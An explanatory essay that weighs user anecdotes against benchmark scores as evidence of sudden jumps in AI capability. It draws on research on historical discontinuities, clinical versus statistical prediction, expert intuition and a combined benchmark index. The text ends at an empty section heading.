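# Anecdote versus benchmark in detecting sudden jumps in AI capability

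## What a sudden jump is, and the two kinds of evidence for it

AI companies, governments and outside researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules that let researchers compare many models. Other evidence comes from programmers, mathematicians and security engineers who use the models at work and sometimes say that a new model can suddenly do things its predecessors could not. Such reports are anecdotes, meaning accounts of what a model did or how it has changed that nobody collected under a fixed test design. Users sometimes describe a jump when scores have risen at their usual pace, or notice little change when scores have jumped. Anyone who monitors AI for risks then has to decide which evidence to believe.

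Managers face the same problem in business. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, says that "when the data and the anecdotes disagree, the anecdotes are usually right". He gave an example in a December 2023 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jeff Bezos*). Early in Amazon's history, the company's data showed that customers waited less than 60 seconds for telephone service, but customers complained of much longer waits. When the head of customer service defended the figure at a weekly business review, Bezos called the number during the meeting and, as he recalls, waited more than ten minutes. He said that Amazon had not been "measuring the right thing" (Fortune, 2023).

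Bezos interprets the saying more narrowly than its wording suggests. He warned against "slavishly" following anecdotes, and he treats a disagreement as a reason to examine the data because, in his view, the company has usually measured the wrong thing. Applied to AI, his advice is to suspect the benchmark, but not necessarily to believe the user. The telephone dispute was also easy to settle, because customers had directly experienced what the figure was supposed to measure and anyone could check it by making a call. A programmer who reports that models have suddenly improved is comparing this month's work with a memory of last month's, usually on different tasks. The word "usually" in the saying also comes from one executive's experience, and Bezos gave no count of the times when the anecdotes were wrong.

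### Step, acceleration and threshold crossing

People use "jump" for three different events. A step is a sudden rise in the level of capability, well above what the earlier trend predicted for that date. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, with or without a step. A threshold crossing happens when steady progress makes a system good enough for some use, so its usefulness jumps without a jump in capability.

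Suppose capability could be measured in points, the best model has 100 today, and the best models have been gaining 10 points a year.

| Month | Old trend continues | Step of 10 points at month 6 | Rate doubles from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 105 | 115 | 110 |
| 12 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 18 | 115 | 125 | 130 |
| 24 | 120 | 130 | 140 |

At month 12, the step and the acceleration both give a score of 120, so a person who saw only that score could not tell which had happened. The difference matters for planning because the old forecast is still usable after a step if every date in it is moved a year earlier, whereas after an acceleration it becomes less accurate every month.

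A threshold crossing can happen without any departure from the old trend. Suppose a firm has a job that a model can do acceptably only if it scores at least 108 points. The month 6 model scores 105 and is useless for the job, while the month 12 model scores 110 and can do it. Capability has risen by only the five points expected from the old trend, but the firm's staff go from ignoring the model to using it every day, and they sincerely say that everything changed within half a year.

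A user is well placed to notice a threshold crossing in their own work, and also a step, if it is large and affects the tasks they do. But they can hardly tell the two apart, since both feel like a model that suddenly works. An acceleration is even harder for a user to notice, because it is a change in a rate, which takes a series of dated observations to detect. Benchmark scores provide such a series. They can show a step soon after a model's release and an acceleration after several releases, but they normally miss a threshold crossing, because the benchmark's designers did not know what level of performance a given firm needed.

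In *the data has changed*, a post on the technology blog Birchtree, the writer recalls giving Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 "tiny tasks" a year earlier and getting a correct result 40% of the time. The writer now gives the later Claude Opus 4.6 whole features to build, and it gets them right 90% of the time. This is more precise than most such reports, and it is good evidence of a large change in usefulness. But the tasks grew, the model changed, and so did the software around it (from the code editor Cursor to Anthropic's Claude Code). The writer also gives only two data points, a year apart, so the anecdote is consistent with a sudden jump, an acceleration or a steady climb past a threshold.

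Benchmarks can also miss jumps because they saturate. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, the benchmark can no longer separate them. If a benchmark in the example above ran out of hard tasks at 105 points, all three columns would look alike from month 6 onwards. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, notes that individual benchmarks saturate quickly and each gives only a narrow picture of what models can do.

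### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the most thorough historical attempt to determine how large a departure from trend must be to count as a jump. AI Impacts, a research group, studied past technologies to learn whether AI progress was likely to be abrupt. The investigation measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress arrived. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year, and a new development now takes it to 800. Those 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

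The group called a discontinuity moderate if it was at least 10 years and large if it was at least 100. It called one "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point fell well outside any plausible continuation of it. Across 38 trends, on subjects from bridge spans to explosives, the group found 88 discontinuities of at least 10 years, spread across 20 of the trends. It found only ten events that produced a discontinuity both large and robust, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nuclear weapons and the Pyramid of Djoser.

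These counts overstate how often jumps happen because the researchers looked for technologies that might have jumped. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes starting from about ninety such suggestions. Even in this sample, only 1.4% of new data points in an average trend were large robust discontinuities. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that no argument the group had seen justified thinking a large jump in AI is more likely than this very low base rate suggests, though it calls the question open.

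The two AI trends in the collection were smooth by this standard. In the playing strength of chess programs, the largest departure from the trend was about four or five years. In image recognition, the 2012 neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, which was based on just two years of competition results. But the standard is coarse for present purposes. The step in the table above is a one-year discontinuity, too small to count, yet a year is a long time for anyone who has to prepare safeguards before a model arrives. The history is a good reason to doubt claims of a century's progress overnight, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a model could arrive a year early.

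One finding from the project that applies more directly to AI is that steps and accelerations tend to come together. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace, the project's lead researcher, counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a confirmed step is a warning that faster progress may follow.

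The other finding is that crossing a threshold on one measure can show up as a sudden jump on another. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then steadily gained speed and range. When they could fly far enough to cross the Atlantic, in 1919, the record speed for a crossing suddenly rose to roughly four times what it had been. A benchmark that gives credit only for finished tasks can jump in the same way, because its scoring rule contains a threshold. Grace adds that someone who followed the speed of rockets could plausibly have predicted the similar jump that came with the first intercontinental missiles.

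### Capability has no natural unit

The points of capability assumed in the table do not exist. A rise from 10°C to 20°C is as large as a rise from 20°C to 30°C, but a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks solved, so how much capability ten percentage points represent depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, describes the typical benchmark as a grab-bag of tasks with a scoring rule on top. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems, a rise of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems all required.

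Despite this objection, test scores can still mostly be used to rank models. If one model scores higher than another on a decent mathematics test, it is probably better at mathematics. But the size of the gap between their scores doesn't measure how much better it is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that this invalidates most claims that AI is "accelerating" or "hitting the wall", because they compare the sizes of gaps.

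The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the clearest example of how the size of a jump depends on the scale used. It is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, so it is measured in a real unit, minutes. Lewis cites 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. That single update added 426 minutes, more than all AI research up to and including Opus 4.5 had achieved, but this is about 1.3 doublings, which is fast but unremarkable. The measurements can't determine which scale to use, so they can't settle whether this was the largest jump in the field's history.

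Epoch AI has tried to build a better scale with its Capabilities Index, which uses a statistical model to combine results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. It regards the index as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but it warns that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. Lewis disputes that the index is linear, partly because the spacing between models depends in part on statistical assumptions. The more serious objection is that designers keep building new benchmarks to separate the newest models, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models.

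Scores and impressions have already clashed over OpenAI's GPT-5. Lewis recounts that many people found the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the move from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although the statistical method behind the index made the later move possibly twice as large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had softened the surprise, or that the data on the older models were too sparse. Lewis replies that the index was never guaranteed to match people's sense of size. If Lewis is right, there is no equivalent here of Bezos's telephone call, because the moves have no true size that either side could have got right.

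This is no reason to prefer anecdotes, because a user's feeling that a leap was huge has no unit either. Lewis does allow that people can rank gaps by feel when the gaps are very unequal. For example, the difference in democracy between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than the one between Iceland and the United States. Judgement fails when the gaps are similar in size. Impressions of AI may therefore be of some use for detecting enormous changes, but of very little use for deciding whether this spring's model improved more than last autumn's.

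A claim of a "big jump" can be checked if it names a measure and an earlier trend ("this model reached in March the score that the trend predicted for December") or a task ("this model finds flaws of a kind that no earlier model found"). AI Impacts measures jumps in years ahead of the trend, so the result doesn't depend on the unit, but it still depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, but 11 to 13 years ahead on the steeper curve that British warships had actually been following.

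### Hits, false alarms and the weight of a report

Once we have defined a jump, we can use signal detection theory to grade a source of evidence. A source's hit rate is the probability that it signals a jump when there is one, and its false alarm rate is the probability that it signals a jump when there is none. Dividing the hit rate by the false alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if a jump happened than if it did not.

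Suppose, using invented figures, that programmers announce a step in 80% of the quarters that contain one and in 20% of the quarters that do not. The likelihood ratio of their announcement is 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. An observer who had put the chance of a step at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 4 to 9, a chance of about 31%. If the programmers raised false alarms in only 2% of the quarters without a step, the ratio would be 40 and the chance about 82%. Users who announce a breakthrough at every release may catch nearly every real step, but their announcements provide almost no evidence that one has occurred. Threshold crossings can add to the false alarms by prompting reports of a step that did not occur.

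A benchmark result that shows no jump also has a likelihood ratio. Suppose a good benchmark registers 90% of jumps and gives a false signal in 5% of quarters without one. If it shows nothing, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.95, and the observer's 10% falls to about 1%. A saturated benchmark might register only 5% of jumps and give a false signal in 1% of quarters without one. If it shows nothing, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, and the 10% barely changes. The absence of a jump on benchmarks can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on whether scores had room to rise.

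In risk monitoring, missing a jump and raising a false alarm both do harm, so monitors can't simply trust users' reports or simply trust benchmark scores. If a jump goes unnoticed, a developer may release a model with safeguards designed for a weaker one, and governments may plan as if dangers were still a year away. According to AI Impacts, advanced AI that arrives through a large discontinuity is also arguably more likely to come sooner than predicted, shift power abruptly and be dangerous. A false alarm takes staff away from other safety work for emergency testing and may delay a harmless release. It also makes the people who raised it less credible the next time they report something.

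## When expert intuition beats statistical rules

Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical rules since the 1920s, and the experts have rarely been more accurate. A statistical rule is a fixed formula that turns data into a judgement, such as an equation that predicts a student's grades from a test score. Most of this research concerns patients, prisoners, students and job applicants, because researchers could later check what happened to them. It gives a general reason to distrust impressions, but it also shows when an experienced person's impression deserves trust.

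### Clinicians against formulas

The earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 people on parole in Illinois. For each person, he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and the number of earlier offences, favoured success or failure. Three prison psychiatrists made their own forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left a sizable share of the cases undecided.

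By 1954 there were about 20 such studies, which the clinical psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every one, after a correction to the only study Meehl had scored in the clinicians' favour. The clinicians often had more information. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors competed with an equation that used only a student's aptitude score and school grades. The counsellors had both numbers, plus further test results, an eight-page personal record and an interview with the student. They did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

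The gap was much wider in a 1941 study by Wittman, who predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Wittman's 30-item scale was right for about 81% of the patients and the psychiatric staff for about 45%, even though the staff helped to judge the outcomes, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were. Many items on the scale were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient, so the scale was more accurate partly because it made better use of the kind of observation psychiatrists were already making.

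The largest comparison of expert judgment with statistical formulas is a meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000). It covers 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on outcomes from medical diagnoses to parole violations and corporate bankruptcy. Each study had to test both methods on the same cases. The experts had to have at least as much information as the formula, and in most studies they had more. A study counted as a win for one side only if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct.

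Grove and Meehl report that, by that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in eight, and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. The final version of the analysis reclassified one of the formulas' 64 studies as a tie. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Grove had hoped to find areas in which clinicians excelled, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, and they were fewer than chance would produce if the two methods were equally good. The clinicians' training and experience made little or no difference.

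Formulas normally match or beat experts, at a lower cost. Nearly half the studies are ties, so it would be an exaggeration to say that formulas normally win. Medical diagnosis may be a partial exception. In the few direct comparisons, published diagnostic rules have rarely been better than doctors' own judgement, and the two have differed mainly in the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

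Later work mainly raised the estimate of how much accuracy people lose. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) analysed 17 studies of hiring and university admissions. As far as possible, they compared experts and formulas that used the same information. The formulas predicted job performance more than 50% better, even though many of the experts knew the jobs and organisations well. Kuncel and colleagues also note that, in the earlier reviews, people collected information effectively but were less good at combining it into a decision.

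That pattern limits how far the research applies to anecdotes and benchmarks. In these studies the formula and the expert mostly worked from the same facts, or the expert had a few extra. But a programmer who uses a new AI model all day may have seen something that no benchmark measures. The research is therefore stronger evidence against forming an overall impression from a pile of scores and user reports than against the user reports themselves.

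### Why simple rules win

Formulas have two advantages, consistency and better weights. Kuncel and colleagues separate the two with the lens model, a framework that the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s. If a judge has no insight beyond the cues that the formula uses, the model reduces to a product:

judge's accuracy = predictability of the outcome × quality of the judge's weights × judge's consistency

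Each term is a correlation, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. In an invented example, the best possible formula has a correlation of 0.6 with later job performance. An interviewer gives the cues roughly the right weights on average, which scores 0.9, but changes the weights from one candidate to the next, which gives a consistency of 0.75. The interviewer's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.41. A formula that applied the interviewer's average weights to every candidate would have an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54.

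In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found this effect in real judgements. He asked 29 clinicians to decide from the personality test profiles of 861 patients whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. He then estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of 11 test scales and used those weights to predict new cases. These models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. When clinicians departed from their usual weights, any special insight improved their accuracy less than the accompanying errors reduced it. A 2008 meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth found more generally that the part of people's judgement that a simple formula could not reproduce had little or no predictive value.

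The weights matter less than one might expect. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), distinguished proper linear models, whose weights are those that best fit the data, from improper ones, whose weights come from somewhere else, such as a decision to weight every cue equally. He presented evidence that even improper models predict better than clinical intuition, and discussed using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

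Suppose two cues, measured on a common scale, have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and the best formula gives the first cue twice the weight of the second. A formula that weights them equally has a correlation of 0.98 with the best one, so it keeps 98% of the best formula's correlation with the outcome. Equal weights work badly if someone includes an irrelevant cue or counts a bad sign as a good one, and Grove and Meehl found that properly weighted formulas performed best. But someone who knows which cues matter, and in which direction, can get most of the best formula's accuracy by weighting them equally.

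One of Dawes's formulas predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) reports that the formula was right for 40 of the 42 couples in a colleague's data. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued. The sample is small, though Harford adds that other small studies gave the same result.

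### Broken legs, real and imagined

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, and a colleague learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The colleague should ignore the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but the colleague can tell without statistics that the injury will keep the professor at home. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that the formula leaves out.

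The exception is narrower than it looks because an override has to meet a high standard. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions and is right 80% of the time. Overruling it means choosing the opposite answer, so a person who overrules it in some cases improves accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of those cases, which is more than two and a half times its usual error rate. Someone who overrules it in a random fifth of cases reduces accuracy from 80% to 68%.

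Almost every case has some unusual detail that can pass for a broken leg. Sarbin's counsellors could look for reasons to depart from the equation in an interview and eight pages of personal history, but the extra information didn't improve their predictions. Clinicians also object that statistics describe groups, while they are treating a unique person. Grove and Meehl answer with a game of Russian roulette. Someone who must play once, and can choose between a revolver with one bullet and a revolver with five, would still care about the odds. They also give little weight to appeals to experience, calling it "only a prestigious synonym for anecdotal evidence" when the person telling the anecdotes has a professional degree.

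An exceptional expert might still beat the formula, but it is hard to know in advance who that is. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies of five clinicians each, in which one or two of the 100 clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has kept no record of their predictions has no grounds for claiming to be one of them.

Demand forecasting provides a good field test of overrides. A company's computer system makes the first forecast, planners adjust it when they think they know better, and sales later show which was closer. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. This is a better record for human judgement than anything in Meehl's review.

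The average combined kinds of adjustment that had very different effects. Relatively large adjustments tended to improve forecasts the most, whereas small ones often made them worse. Fildes and colleagues also found that upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and that planners more often got the direction wrong when they adjusted upwards, which suggests a general bias towards optimism. In an earlier article on the same research, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin concluded that the companies adjusted far too much, and asked planners whether accuracy would suffer at all if they made half as many adjustments.

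The result for large adjustments fits Meehl's exception. A planner who changes a forecast drastically probably knows of a definite cause, such as a promotion or the loss of a big customer, while one who raises it by a few per cent may only feel that the number looks low. A large adjustment may therefore be a rough sign that the planner has found a broken leg. The planners' errors leaned toward optimism, which is less encouraging for reports of a jump in AI, because such reports adjust a trend upward. But planners may be unusually hopeful about their own company's sales, so the same bias may not apply to other subjects.

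### Firefighters, nurses and stock pickers

Much of the evidence for intuition comes from a different group of researchers, who study experts at work. Gary Klein, one of the founders of this tradition, wanted to know how fire commanders make good decisions with no time to compare options. They usually thought of only one course of action, not the two he had expected them to weigh up. It came to mind because the fire resembled others they had seen or imagined. They then imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, changed it if it had a flaw, and turned to another idea only if that failed.

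Nurses in newborn intensive care units showed a similar skill. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter reported in 1993 that the nurses could recognise infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but when the researchers questioned them closely about particular babies, they identified a range of cues. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a training course on them.

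Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on judgement, assessed candidates for officer training as a young psychologist in the Israeli army. After each assessment, he felt he could predict how the candidate would do. Feedback from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt just as sure about each candidate. He called this unjustified confidence the "illusion of validity" and found it in the stock market too.

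Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they say they were surprised by how little they disagreed. They adopted the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings to mind something the expert has learned. Chess masters, for example, learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. If this is how intuition works, it can be skilled only under two conditions.

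One condition is a regular environment, in which the cues an expert can observe are reliably linked to the outcomes being judged. A building about to collapse probably shows early signs. A share's future price has no comparable signs, at least in public information, because traders would already have acted on them and moved the price. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but better judgement improves results over time.

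The other condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the regularities through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses see many cases and soon find out how each one ended. Kahneman and Klein contrast them with psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who may get good feedback on their short-term judgements but get late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on their long-term ones. Practice cannot make up for a lack of regularity. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

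These conditions also explain the results of Meehl and his successors. The outcomes in those studies were hard to predict, so the useful cues were weak. Statistical analysis finds weak cues better than people do, and a formula applies them consistently. Kahneman and Klein know of no studies in this tradition in which clinicians missed a strong, simple cue that the formula used. They add that rules also outperform people in very predictable settings, such as automatic trains at airports, where people fail mainly because their attention lapses.

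The evidence for the intuition of firefighters and nurses is weaker in one respect than the evidence against that of clinicians. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by peer judgment or a history of success and compare them with less experienced people, whereas Meehl compared experts with a formula. A nurse could be far better than a novice and still worse than a statistical rule that nobody has built yet. Kahneman and Klein's account of the nurses also reports no false alarm rate, so it shows that nurses caught real infections early but not how often they suspected infections in healthy babies.

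Often, however, there is no formula to compare expert intuition with. Kahneman and Klein say that building a good one requires, among other things, the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar past cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change in a way that makes the formula obsolete. Researchers predicting grades have all of this, but there are very few past jumps in AI capability to fit a formula for detecting them to.

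### Why confidence is no guide

People can feel sure of an intuition whether or not they meet the two conditions. According to Kahneman and Klein, they can't tell from the experience of having an intuition whether it came from skill. Their confidence depends largely on whether the available information forms a coherent story. A few weak pieces of evidence that agree with each other can therefore make people more confident than they should be.

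A well-known puzzle shows how a wrong answer can feel right. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at leading universities such as Harvard got it wrong, as did about 90% at some less selective ones, though checking the answer takes seconds. More generally, *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

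A short record of success can also mislead. When many people make bold forecasts, some will be right by chance, and Kahneman and Klein warn that these forecasters and their admirers easily mistake luck for skill. Agreement between people helps only if they reached their views separately. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman described an experiment in which people guess the number of coins in a jar. The average guess gets more accurate as more people guess independently, but if they hear one another, the first guess influences the second and they start to share the same error.

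A safer test is to ask what the person was judging and how they could have learned to judge it. People can be skilled at some tasks in their job and not at others, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may be skilled with hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much less skilled at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, and neither the analyst nor the client can easily tell where the skill ends.

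Programmers are in a similar position when they judge AI. Many times a day, they learn within minutes or hours whether a piece of generated code works. But they get almost no feedback on whether capability across the whole field has departed from its trend, so their skill at judging code is not evidence that they can judge the trend.

### Kind and wicked environments

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, in which feedback is accurate, from wicked ones, in which it teaches the wrong lesson. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and he infected the patients himself because he did not wash his hands in between. His feedback was regular and fairly quick, and it confirmed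 his hunches every time.

A wicked environment is more dangerous than an unpredictable one because its feedback can strengthen a mistaken belief. Someone who picks shares at random will see some of them fail, while the physician had every reason to trust himself more each year. Milder versions are common. A recruiter who never learns how the rejected applicants would have done sees only part of the evidence, and a manager who gives the best projects to the employees who seem most promising helps them succeed and so confirms the original opinion.

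James Shanteau's 1992 review sorted professions by whether researchers had found real expertise in them. Kahneman and Klein summarise the results as follows.

| Researchers' findings | Professions |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
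| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

Shanteau looked for features of the tasks that could explain the difference. Experts did better when outcomes were predictable, when they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and when the thing they were judging stayed the same. Soil and grain don't change while someone is judging them, whereas most of the professions with poor results have to predict what people will do.

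Judging AI models only partly meets these standards. A model can fail in the same way repeatedly, so its users can learn the pattern, and many of its mistakes come to light quickly. But developers replace models every few months, so what a user learns about one model soon goes out of date.

### When the past stops being a guide

A real discontinuity is difficult for both sides. If intuition is recognition, it depends on past patterns, and a discontinuity by definition breaks from them. After a brief look, chess masters can remember a position from a real game far better than novices can, but Larrick and Feiler recount a classic experiment in which this advantage disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Kahneman and Klein give a more serious example of firefighters in a burning skyscraper whose steel supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The firefighters were experienced,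 but they had never had a chance to learn how such a building behaves.

A formula fitted to old data does no better, and its output doesn't show when those data have become irrelevant. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to supervise any formula that replaces human judgement and to look out for changes in the environment. They also cite evidence that people become more passive and less watchful when decisions are automated.

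What supervisors can contribute depends on whether the task is to notice that something is unlike the past or to judge how large the difference is. An expert who knows what normal looks like can notice a departure from it without having seen the new thing before. Kahneman and Klein regard this ability as a mark of true expertise. Their example is a physician who realises that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar disease and starts a deliberate search for the diagnosis. The physician's intuition is useful here even though it hasn't produced an answer. They explain that people can learn to detect broken patterns in the outside world, as this physician does, but have little ability to tell their own good intuitions from bad ones.

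Judging the size of the change is a different task because it needs a scale, and the expert's scale comes from cases that no longer apply. People usually answer anyway, by substituting an easier question. Kahneman and Klein describe Julie, a student who read fluently at age four, and ask readers to guess her average university grade. Most people choose a grade about as impressive as her early reading. But early reading predicts university grades only weakly, so the best guess is much closer to average. If the correlation were 0.3, the best guess for a child who read two standard deviations above average (better than about 98% of children) would be a grade only 0.6 standard deviations above average (better than about 73% of students). People make the same mistake when they see an astonishing demonstration of a new AI model and conclude that AI as a whole has made an equally astonishing leap.

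Estimates of size are also easy to sway. People give much higher estimates of the average price of a German car if researchers first ask them whether it is more or less than $100,000 than if the first question mentions $30,000. The difference can be as much as $35,000, half the gap between the two figures, and people confidently deny that the first question affected them. A user who has read that a new model is the biggest advance in years therefore starts with a high estimate before trying it.

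The evidence that experts can detect novelty is much stronger than the evidence that they can judge its size, but even the evidence for detection is incomplete. It comes mainly from descriptions of experts at work, which record the anomalies they caught more reliably than the ones they missed or imagined. The demand planners do seem to have had some sense of size, since their large adjustments were the most useful. However, many of the events behind such adjustments, such as promotions, recur, so planners can learn roughly how they affect sales, which nobody can do for events that have never happened before.

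Kahneman and Klein still differed about how far to trust experts in new situations. Klein told McKinsey that business intuitions are often valuable even where the environment is only moderately regular, and that methods for avoiding error can also suppress insights. Kahneman was wary of intuition about anything unique, and preferred to postpone it until the other information was in. But Klein also said that nobody should simply act on a gut feeling. He would treat it as "an important data point" and then examine it deliberately. On either view, a security engineer's report that a model has found a kind of flaw no earlier model found deserves prompt investigation, but the same engineer's claim that models have become ten times more capable needs a measurement to support it.

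## How quickly a benchmark index can detect an acceleration

An index that combines many benchmarks is the most promising way to check an engineer's claim about the size of a jump, such as that models have become ten times more capable. But the index needs several scores from after an acceleration before it can show one. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tested how long that takes by simulating years of benchmark results in which they knew whether and when progress had sped up. With a moderate amount of noise, their method detected a doubling of pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulated histories with no acceleration.

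### How the index works

The index is built on one equation, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α, is high when the tasks are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, α is low and the score rises slowly as capability grows.

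The researchers started with only the scores, 1,324 of them from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and searched for the values of C, D and α that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Most models had taken only some of the tests, but the fit still lets the researchers compare two models with no test in common if a third model shares a test with each.

The scale has no natural zero, because adding the same amount to every C and every D leaves the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year from 2023 onwards.

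The equation treats capability as a single number, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models, for example, do better on one programming benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on a test of identifying where photographs were taken. A sudden improvement in one skill would raise scores on a few of the 38 benchmarks, and the fit would treat much of the increase as error. An index is therefore a poor way to check a security engineer's report that models have become much better at finding one kind of flaw.

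### Lost sensitivity near the ceiling

The equation also shows that the same gain in capability raises a benchmark score less when the score is already near 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4, and a new model has 0.25 more units of capability than the old one, which is about five and a half months of progress at the usual pace. The gain adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the number inside the function. This would raise a score of 50% to 73%, but a score of 95% only to 98%.

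The smaller gain is also harder to tell from chance. On a benchmark of 200 questions, chance typically shifts the gap between two such models by about 5 percentage points in the middle of the range and by about 2 points near the top. So the gain of 23 points is nearly five times the noise, while the gain of 3 points is less than twice as large as the noise. Mistakes in the answer key make this worse, because a flawless model scores only 97% if the key is wrong for 3% of the questions.

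Combining benchmarks helps because a harder test can still measure gains after models approach the maximum score on an easier one. For example, if two benchmarks have slopes of 4 and difficulties of 1.5 and 2.5, a model with a capability of 2.25 scores 95% on the easier test and 27% on the harder one. A successor with a capability of 2.5 scores 98% and 50%. The index can detect this gain from the harder test, where the score nearly doubles, even though the score on the easier test barely changes.

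This works only if someone has already built the harder test and run enough models on it. The researchers warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost every model so far has scored near zero on them. The curve is as flat near zero as it is near 100%, so these scores give little information about where it will start to rise. Difficulty estimates are therefore least certain for the tests an index will need to measure future models.

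### Jumps that a scoring rule creates

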